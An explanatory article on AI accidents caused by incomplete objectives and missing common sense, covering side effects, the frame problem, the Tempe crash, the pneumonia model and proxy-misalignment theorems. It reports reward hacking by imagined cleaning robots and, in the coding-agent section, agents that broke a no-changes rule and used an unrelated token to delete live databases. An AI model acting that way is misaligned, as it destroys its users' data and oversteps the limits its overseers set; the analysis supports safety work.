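# Accidents from missing common sense and incomplete prior information in learning systems

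## What designers assume and learning systems are not told

A learning system can do exactly what its designers trained or told it to do and still cause harm. This happens when the goal they wrote down, the examples they trained it on or its model of the world leaves out something they took for granted, such as the fact that people mind when a robot breaks their furniture. AI safety researchers count such cases as accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine learning system because its builders specified the wrong objective, were careless about the learning process or made some other implementation error.

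The missing information is often common sense, the everyday knowledge of how things work and what people mind. People leave it unsaid because they expect everyone to share it. Someone who asks a colleague to carry a box across the room does not add "and don't knock over the vase on the way". Amodei and colleagues consider a robot that is given the same task and rewarded only for moving the box. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designer specified "perform task X", but should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

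### A robot, a parcel and a vase

For example, a parcel robot might earn 10 points for a delivery and lose 1 point for every step. The direct route takes 4 steps but breaks a vase, which a 6-step detour would avoid. The robot's owner would count the broken vase as a loss of 20 points, but nobody included that in the scoring.

| Route | Steps | Vase | Robot's score | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
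| Direct | 4 | broken | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 20 = −14 |
| Detour | 6 | whole | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |

The robot breaks the vase because doing so scores 6 points, 2 more than the detour. This leaves the owner 18 points worse off than the detour would have.

A learning system maximises an *objective*, a function that scores outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it receives a number called a *reward* at each step (in this example, −1 for a step and +10 on delivery), and the objective is the total reward. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation. "Go straight" is one policy and "go round" is another, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest total reward.

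The points are a *proxy objective*, the objective that the robot actually has, as opposed to what its owner wants. The condition of the vase is an *omitted feature*, something people care about that is missing from the written objective. A *side effect* is any change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require, and a negative side effect is one that people object to. The broken vase is a negative side effect, while wheel marks on a dusty floor are a side effect that probably nobody minds.

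The objective gives the same score to two outcomes that match in deliveries and steps and differ only in whether the vase breaks. Amodei and colleagues describe this as an implicit expression of indifference, which is accurate because the objective doesn't reward breaking vases as such. If both routes took 4 steps, the robot might take either. But if the detour were even one step longer, the robot would go straight and break the vase, because the direct route would score 6 points and the detour 5. The direct route would still score 6 if ten vases stood in the way.

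Better learning does not help here. A fully trained robot will hit the vase every time, even though a half-trained one might miss it by luck. Amodei and colleagues therefore classify negative side effects among the failures that would remain even after perfect learning on infinite data.

A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the vase would make the robot go around it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket, scrape a wall, or damage something else in the building, and the designer can penalize only the hazards that come to mind.

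Amodei and colleagues think side effects deserve more than task-by-task attention from designers, because side effects are much more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over furniture, so a general remedy might carry over from one to the other. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people's surroundings already reflect what people want, and a random change is more likely to make those surroundings worse than better. They offer no experiment to support this plausibility argument, which presumably holds better in a furnished office than in a building due for demolition.

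If the argument is right, though, a robot could start by assuming it. A *prior* is what a system assumes before it sees evidence about the case at hand. Amodei and colleagues suggest leaving the robot uncertain about its reward function and giving it a prior that random changes are probably harmful. Such a robot would have some reason to go around the vase even if nobody had ever mentioned vases to it. They also suggest subtracting points for change itself, an idea researchers now call an *impact penalty*.

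### Failures that look similar

Reward hacking also begins with a wrong objective, but in that case the system scores well without doing the job. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess. It can disable its own vision and collect full reward in a filthy office. The parcel robot does deliver the parcel. Inspecting the office would reveal the cleaning robot's failure, but checking the delivery would not reveal the harm the parcel robot caused. A *harmful success* is a run like the parcel robot's, in which the agent completes its task correctly but also causes harm nobody asked for. To notice one, an inspector has to look at things that were never part of the task.

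The two failures can overlap. Another imagined robot earns reward in proportion to the bleach it uses, because using more bleach ordinarily means doing more cleaning. It pours the bleach down the drain, which games the reward and can also damage the drain.

Sometimes designers have a good way to judge the result but cannot use it often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray mobile phones. The people in the office could settle any doubtful case, but they will not answer questions all day, so the robot has to extrapolate from a few answers and may do it badly. Amodei and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for the search for ways around this problem.

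An accident can also happen when the objective is correct. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system learned in and the conditions it is used in. For example, habits a robot learned while cleaning an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Or suppose the parcel robot's designers did penalise it 20 points for breaking a vase, but trained it only in empty corridors. It drives through a vase because it has no experience of vases and does not recognise one. Adding a penalty would not help, because the scoring already includes one. A real accident may involve gaps in both the objective and the robot's experience.

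Misuse and attacks are easier to distinguish from accidents, because accidents are by definition unintended. A person who orders the robot to smash a rival's vase is misusing it, and an outsider who tampers with its camera so that it hits the vase is attacking it. Amodei and colleagues treat security and privacy as separate problems from accidents. Locks and passwords stop some attackers, but they don't prevent a robot from causing harm that neither its owner nor its builder intended.

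### Three older problems about things left unsaid

AI researchers were writing programs that reasoned about actions in formal logic decades before anyone trained a cleaning robot. These programs could use only the facts that someone had written down, so missing facts caused problems almost immediately. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) describes three such problems: determining what stays true when an agent acts, what else must change, and when it is reasonable to assume that the action will succeed.

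The *frame problem*, which dates from 1969, is the question of what stays true after an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an agent that paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A person would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. A program with only one rule for painting and one for moving can conclude only that the object is in the garden, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

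The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But M actions and N properties require nearly M × N such rules, so a modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs close to 100,000. The programmer would rather have a single default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

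That default was awkward to write down because it has open-ended exceptions, and in classical logic a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. Researchers built new logics that allow this and spent much of the 1980s and 1990s on the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers still have no generally accepted account of how a machine could work out which of its countless facts are relevant to its task. For example, taking a cup out of a cupboard matters to a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf is now bare.

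The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions, which are too numerous to list for each action. The standard example, which Ginsberg and Smith introduced in *Reasoning About Action II* in the late 1980s, is a living room with two air ducts in the floor. Winslett added an owner, Aunt Agatha, and a robot servant. A newspaper covers one duct, and Agatha, who is in the kitchen, tells the robot to put the television on the other. If the newspaper stays where it is, both ducts are then blocked and the room becomes stuffy. Agatha did not mention air, and the description of moving a television does not include stuffiness, so the program has to derive this effect from a general rule about ducts. In the terminology of 2016, the stuffy room is a side effect.

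The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken and must fit each other, and someone will always think of a further requirement. Ginsberg and Smith divide the problem into parts: the program's language may lack the terms for some condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, or the program may be too slow to check them all before every action. A designer who tries to list everything a robot must not break faces much the same obstacles.

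McCarthy's best illustration is a man who won't accept a puzzle's unstated assumptions. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The man proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". When bridges are ruled out, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. He objects to the correct solution because the boat might leak.

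Adding sentences to the puzzle cannot solve this problem. McCarthy instead proposed a rule of reasoning called circumscription, under which one assumes that the only relevant things, and the only obstacles, are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. He noted that in a puzzle one can treat the result as settled by convention, but at a real riverbank it is only a conjecture, and one should be ready to find a bridge. He also doubted that probabilities could solve the problem, since people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they even think of sea monsters, let alone assign them a probability.

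Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that side effects seem "intuitively" related to the frame problem. They are related, since in each case a person has left out what seemed too obvious to state. But solving the frame problem would not save the vase. The robot would correctly predict that the vase will break and would break it anyway, because the prediction has no bearing on its score. A safe robot needs the prediction and also a reason to act on it. The two problems also have opposite defaults, since a property that nobody mentions is assumed to stay as it is under the law of inertia but is free to change under an objective.

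### The software agent that freed the disk

Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to supply that reason in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which ranks above the duty to obey orders. They worked on softbots, programs that carry out a user's commands on a computer, and they open with two imagined mishaps in which the agent carries out its orders. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

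Weld and Etzioni propose two kinds of constraint, which a user writes once and the agent applies to every later task. The strong kind is `dont-disturb`. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if every instance of C that holds at the start still holds after each action in the plan. In their example, C is the condition that a file is either on tape or still on the disk, so the agent may delete only files that have a backup. The constraint overrides orders, so if the agent can free space only by deleting files that have no copy, it should refuse.

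The weak kind, `restore`, covers tidying up, such as closing drawers, hanging up the phone, and recompressing files the agent had to unpack. C may fail along the way, but if it held at the start it must hold again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. Orders override `restore`, on the reasoning that a user would rather have a request carried out untidily than not at all.

Both definitions compare the world with its state when the agent received the command, so the agent need not clean up after other people, and a file that was already unprotected may stay that way. Because only new violations count, an agent that does nothing satisfies every constraint, and no set of constraints can contradict itself.

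To enforce `dont-disturb`, the planner checks each action before adding it to a plan. Say it is considering the deletion of `paper.tex`, which has no backup. The planner has four possible responses:

- *Disavow* the threat, if the harmful condition already held at the start. It did not, since the file exists.
- *Confront* it, if the harm follows only under some condition that the planner can prevent. Deletion has no such condition.
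- *Evade* it, by making the constraint true in another way. The planner can copy the file to tape first.
- *Refuse* the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

So the softbot backs up the file or leaves it alone. The check takes little computation, which was much of its appeal. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving the agent a full ranking of world states, but such an agent must look for the best plan and may have to compare all of them, whereas theirs stops at any plan that reaches the goal within the constraints. However, their agent cannot trade one outcome off against another. A reinforcement learner such as the parcel robot makes every choice by such trade-offs, so it will break a vase to save two steps if its reward includes no penalty for the breakage.

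Under `dont-disturb`, with C meaning that the vase is intact, the parcel robot takes the detour. Under `restore`, it may well take the direct route and break the vase. The planner handles `restore` in two phases. It first finds a way to reach the goal without considering cleanup, then adds whatever cleanup it can. If the first phase selects the direct route, the second finds no action that mends a vase, so the planner drops that cleanup goal and goes ahead. Weld and Etzioni describe this flaw but say they had not met it in practice, because most actions in a file system or a kitchen are easy to reverse.

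The method's larger limits come from its assumptions. The planner needs complete and correct information about the starting state, fully predictable actions, and a world that only it changes. A robot in an office has none of these, and Weld and Etzioni say that how to weaken these assumptions is the most important question they leave open. The method also relies on users to write the constraints. If a user tells the softbot that files without backups matter, it will protect those files, but it will not check before deleting anything else that nobody listed.

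## Finding where the omission lies: objective, training data or world model

Anyone who wants to add to a softbot's list of protected things, or to repair a learning system after an accident, first has to find out what is missing and where it should have been. A robot might break a vase because its reward ignores vases, because it trained in corridors that had none, or because its software has no way to represent a vase. Each fault needs a different repair, and three questions help to tell them apart:

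- **The objective question.** Would a perfect optimiser of the written objective, with a true model of the world, still do the harm? If so, the objective omits something that people care about, and better learning will not help.
- **The data question.** Would more representative data have prevented the harm? If so, the system could have learned the missing fact but never had the chance.
- **The model question.** Does the system's model of the world lack the relevant variable or causal link altogether? If so, someone has to change the model before extra data can do much good.

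In some cases, the omission is easy to locate. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that minimises travel time and so drives through puddles at full speed, soaking people nearby. The fault is in the objective, which does not penalise soaking pedestrians, so even perfect knowledge of puddles would not slow the car down. The paper also cites a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. This problem came to light only after the product reached Asia. Trials in homes where people sleep on the floor would probably have exposed it, so the omission seems to lie in the data.

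Most real accidents are less clear-cut, and the answer to more than one question can be yes. Answering them also requires knowing what would have happened under other conditions, which an investigator can rarely observe directly. Detailed logs are usually the best evidence, and the Tempe crash left many.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

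The car's software detected an object, assigned it to a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. The software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

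| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
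| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car therefore tracked the woman for about four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of it. When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour, it held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the human operator to take over if the danger was real. By then, avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than the software's limits permitted. In that situation, the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, not hard braking to soften the impact.

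The main fault was not in the objective. The planner changed course for anything it predicted would enter the car's path, so if the system had predicted from the start that she was crossing, the car would have had time to stop. The braking rule is an exception because it gave no value to reducing the speed of impact once a crash was unavoidable, and perfect prediction would not have changed that.

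A lack of driving experience is not a convincing explanation either, because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this. So the company knew about jaywalkers but had not built that knowledge into the software. Better training data might still have helped with recognition. The software could predict a mid-road crossing from a person's speed if it continuously classed that person as a pedestrian, but it never classed this woman as one.

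The omission is clearest in the world model. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The designers had assumed that people cross roads at crosswalks. The software also treated an object as new whenever its class changed, whereas a person who first mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist would still have remembered where she had been a second earlier.

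Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then, its software considered that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash whose details it already knew. Uber said it regretted the crash and had made critical improvements (Fortune, 2019).

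However, the NTSB named the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, as the probable cause, not the software. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. The omission in the software became fatal because the other safeguards were missing or failed. After the crash, Uber restored Volvo's braking and put a second person in the car. Those changes would also protect against omissions that nobody has found yet.

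### The patients whose asthma seemed to protect them

The pneumonia case never became an accident, because researchers found the problem before they put the model to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program in the project learned if-then rules from patient records, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

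The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Doctors also suspected that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and get to hospital faster, according to Caruana's 2017 talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20 per cent would die at home. In one of the project's datasets, about 11 per cent of all patients died, so a model that learns the 5 per cent figure rates asthma patients as at lower risk than average. A hospital that relies on the model sends them home, where 20 per cent of them die.

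More records from the same hospitals would only make the model's 5 per cent estimate more precise. The model would need records of asthma patients who stayed at home, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to change or randomise people's care just to collect such data. So training data should count as representative only if it represents the decision the model will inform. Even records of every pneumonia patient in the country could fail to meet that standard.

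The answer to the objective question is also yes. The model's task was to predict who dies under the care that patients normally receive, and a perfect predictor would still rate asthma as low-risk. The hospital needed to know who would die without hospital care. The answer to the model question is yes as well, since none of the 46 patient features in the dataset records whether a patient went to intensive care. One hidden assumption, that past deaths show how dangerous a condition is, accounts for all three answers. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) says the same model suits a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know how many customers will die under ordinary care, so the model lacks nothing the insurer needs.

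The researchers in the 1990s responded by not using their most accurate models, which were neural networks, on patients. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers knew several ways to correct how a network treated asthma, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

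Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 of the old patient records and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can view each score as a graph and edit it. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two similar patterns that the earlier study had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk.

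An editable model helps only someone who recognises an odd pattern, which doctors could do here because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. If they delete the asthma score, the model treats asthma as making no difference, which is also wrong. To replace the score, they have to decide for themselves how much risk asthma adds, because the records do not contain that information.

### Models with the same score that behave differently

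The researchers in the 1990s were right to worry about what they could not see, because a developer can learn little about it from a good test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The developer gets one of these models more or less by chance.

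Researchers trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the numbers a network starts from. Image classifiers that scored almost identically on ordinary test pictures had diverging scores on pictures with altered contrast or heavy pixelation. Models that detect diabetic eye disease agreed closely on familiar kinds of photograph, but varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data.

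D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infected people initially grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. A model with β = 0.5 and D = 4 and another with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25, so they fit the first weeks of the outbreak equally well. But each early case leads to β × D new ones, which is 2 in the first model and 3.5 in the second. At the peak, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first model and about 36 per cent in the second. Someone ordering hospital beds needs to know which model is right, and more precise counts from those early weeks will not show which one it is.

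Even a dataset that represents the test conditions perfectly may not determine which of several models training produces. Information that distinguishes these models helps, such as pictures from the new camera or, in the epidemic example, a measurement of how long people stay infectious. A developer can also add a requirement to the training, once someone has worked out what it should be.

Random variation between training runs also makes repairs harder to judge. Suppose a developer adds new data after an accident, retrains the system and finds that the harm no longer occurs. The new data may have fixed the problem, but a different random seed might have done the same. To tell which, the developer would have to retrain several times with the new data and several times without it, then test every version in the situation that caused the accident.

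### Cars that waited for seagulls

Self-driving cars in Boston had the opposite problem from Uber's car, because they stopped for seagulls and stayed stopped. The birds stood in the street and would not move for traffic, and developers had programmed the cars not to run into obstacles. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that a human driver knows that edging forward will startle the birds into moving. The cars lacked this knowledge until their developers added it.

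The objective of not running over seagulls was sound. A car with an accurate model of the world would have crept forward until the birds left. The problem appeared during driving in Boston, but recordings of cars waiting behind seagulls would not have taught the software much. It needed to learn that the car's movement causes the birds to move, and it could have learned this only by creeping forward itself or by watching human drivers do so.

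Saisubramanian and colleagues use the case to argue that a system can have bad side effects even when its objective matches what its users want. The argument seems right, although a stalled car is a mild example and arguably just a failure to finish the task. The safety of the repair also depends on how well the car can tell a seagull from a toddler, because edging forward is a sensible way to move only the seagull.

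### Coding agents that deleted live data

Coding agents are language models that write code and run commands on a user's computers, often with little supervision. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during what *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a deployment task. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, said he had told the agent to make no changes without permission. If so, the agent had been given the rule and broke it, so the accident did not come from an unstated wish. The unsafe assumption was that an instruction would be enough to protect live data that the agent could still reach from its development environment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

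The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call by the agent to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the live database and all the backups stored at the same level. Tom's Hardware reported that this took nine seconds and that the business lost months of customer data.

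The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for safe testing. It tried to fix a mismatch between login credentials by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of live volumes. Railway did not require confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

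It is hard to tell here whether the omission lies in the objective, because a language model's objective is not written in one place. It includes the user's request, any standing instructions and whatever preferences the model picked up in training, which nobody can read directly. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, say that the user meant the agent to stay in staging but that nothing in the instruction enforced this. Taken literally, the request gave the agent no reason to spare anything outside staging, but a competent engineer would have understood the limit without being told.

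A shortage of general training data probably doesn't explain the deletion, since any large language model has almost certainly been trained on many warnings about deleting live databases. The agent may instead have lacked local facts, such as which volume held live data and where the backups were. Rerunning the task on a harmless copy, with the live volume clearly labelled, would test this. The agent was missing a fact if it then leaves the volume alone, but if it still deletes the volume, its objective gave it no reason to preserve the data and better labels will not be enough.

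Crane emphasizes that the agent "confessed in writing", which is weak evidence for a diagnosis. A language model asked to explain its mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what led to the action. The token's list of permissions is more informative. It shows that people had also made the unsafe assumptions that a token for web addresses could only change web addresses and that a backup would survive the loss of the original. A hurried human employee could have done the same damage with the same token.

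Railway helped PocketOS recover data and patched its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. As at Replit, the reported repairs limit what an agent can destroy and do not depend on teaching it what people object to, so they will help whatever the rerun would show. Such limits seem worth having, given that Ji and colleagues found agents crossing a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted on a set of often vague instructions.

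### Seven properties of a side effect

A developer who knows where the omission lies knows what to repair, but the kind of repair also depends on the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | a splashed pedestrian; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signals |
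| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | a mark on a wall; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | one road has puddles; every road has puddles |
| Frequency | common or rare | a robot dirties rugs in a house full of rugs; in a house with one |
| Stochasticity | certain or probabilistic, given the same conditions | a robot always dirties a rug it crosses; it sometimes slips and scratches a wall |
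| Observability | full, partial or none | the robot's sensors register the scratch; they do not |
| Exclusivity | blocks the task or does not | seagulls stop the car; the car arrives but has splashed someone |

The remedy depends most on severity. A safety-critical effect calls for taking the system out of service, redesigning it and testing it again, as Uber had to do. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are less serious but still matter. For these, a developer can leave the system running and add a penalty that the system learns from people's complaints. The researchers' own method lets the agent give up a fixed amount of task performance to cause less harm. They warn against using it for safety-critical effects because the task still comes first.

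Whether the harm can be avoided matters almost as much. If every road to the destination has puddles, a car that must never splash will not arrive, but one that only has to keep splashing low can drive through them slowly. Some methods make the agent stop when it finds no harmless plan. Stopping is sensible for a robot near a crowd, but a nuisance if the worst outcome is a wet coat. Someone has to ask the people affected how much harm they will accept.

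Whether an agent can help correct an omission depends on what it can observe. A robot may detect a scratch on the wall without knowing that people mind scratches, and feedback can teach it this. If the robot's model does not represent the wall's surface, it cannot apply a penalty for scratches unless it can at least detect the conditions that lead to them. When it cannot, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that people can change the surroundings instead, for example by rolling up a rug before the robot pushes a box across the room.

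The idea behind Weld and Etzioni's `restore` was to clean up afterwards, which is possible only if the action is reversible. Reversibility depends on the surroundings as well as on the action. Deleting a database is reversible while a separate backup exists, but at PocketOS one command deleted both the database and its backup.

Stochasticity mostly limits which remedies are available. Eight of the ten methods in the survey handle only effects that occur every time the same conditions hold, so they don't suit a robot that scratches the wall on one trip in fifty.

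Frequency and exclusivity affect how easy the problem is to find more than how easy it is to fix. A rare effect may never turn up in testing. An effect that blocks the task is hard to miss, because the passengers in a car stuck behind a seagull will report it. But the asthma pattern helped the model with its task by making its predictions of who would die more accurate.

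## Judging how much harm an omitted feature can do

Developers often have to estimate how severe a side effect will be before it happens. Leaving the vase out of the parcel robot's objective can lose the owner at most 18 points, because the vase can break only once. Other omissions do more harm the longer the system optimises. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives mathematical conditions under which this happens.

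Their model describes the world by L features, and a person always prefers more of each. The features share limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the features, where J is smaller than L. The robot then gradually changes the world until its proxy score is as high as the resources allow, or as close to that as it can get.

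Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the model requires the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The total rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting value. The same happens whichever two features the proxy covers.

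### Early gains, then unlimited losses

A smaller example shows how severe the loss can be. Suppose a person's utility is ln x + ln y, where x and y are amounts of two things the person needs, such as food and water. Each added unit of either raises utility by less than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either amount approaches zero. A shared budget limits x + y to at most 10. The robot starts with 2 of each, and its proxy includes only x.

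| x | y | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 9.58 | 1.39 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 |

At first the robot can raise x from spare budget without reducing y. At (8, 2) the budget is used up, and any further increase in x has to come out of y. The proxy score can still rise by almost 2 points, but the robot loses the whole gain in pursuing them and then does unlimited damage.

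A developer who checks the robot at (8, 2) will find that utility has doubled. The measurement is correct, but it covers only the period before x and y began to compete, so early improvement does not show that the objective is complete. It helps to ask where the gains come from, since a softbot that frees disk space by deleting temporary files may look safe until it runs out of them.

### Why the theorem holds

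Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, under two conditions. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The argument runs as follows:

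1. Choose a level of utility, such as the starting level of 1.39. Among the possible states that are at least this good, find the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that there is one, and in the example it is (9.58, 0.42).
2. From that state, take a little from an omitted feature and spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. This raises the proxy score.
3. The highest proxy score the robot can reach is therefore greater than the score of any state with a utility of 1.39 or more.
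4. The robot keeps improving its score, so it eventually passes 9.58. Every state beyond that point is worse than the start.

The argument does not depend on the robot's algorithm or on how many features the proxy covers. A proxy that covers 99 of 100 features can fail in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier said informally that an optimiser will often set the variables missing from its objective "to extreme values".

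The first condition would fail if the person's utility were x + y, because the person would not mind losing a unit of y for each unit of x gained, however far the exchange went. The second fails if something stops y from falling below 1. The robot then has to stop at (9, 1), where utility is 2.20, still higher than at the start. A developer can therefore ask how low an omitted feature could go and whether that would be worse than having no robot. Safeguards such as separate backups can raise the feature's minimum.

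NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), published reviewers' comments on the paper. One reviewer objected that its results depend heavily on the assumption that people always want more of every feature. The reviewer also thought that the theorems amount to fairly simple intuitions. That seems fair, but the formal version makes clear which conditions to check.

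Another reviewer objected that the model assumes an AI that can take any action, while existing systems had narrow tasks. This objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now that coding agents can run almost any command on a company's computers. The same reviewer doubted that a single number can represent human preferences. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise argues that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function.

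### Testing the assumptions

If x and y had separate budgets, the robot could raise x to 10 and leave y at 2, for a utility of 3.00, and it would gain nothing by draining y. But many things people value compete for time, money, space or attention. The parcel robot breaks the vase to save two steps, and the softbot deletes documents to save disk space. A lack of competition removes the incentive to do harm, but harm can still occur without an incentive. The PocketOS agent had no apparent use for the space the live data occupied, yet it deleted the data.

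Weak optimisation can also help, since a robot that stops at x = 8 leaves the person better off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They start from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For a humanoid robot, this probably means falling over and staying there, which is useless but fairly safe. They then let the agent pursue a proxy but penalise it for departing from such policies. Under a mild condition, pursuing even a proxy that carries very little information about what people want can improve on the starting point, provided the penalty is strong enough.

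A very capable agent with a fixed objective is another matter. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about people's preferences to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. V is the level below which they call performance catastrophic, and ε is roughly the performance from optimising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, here those of two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The minimum grows as outcomes become harder to bring about, because the objective must then rank many alternatives correctly in case the best ones are out of reach.

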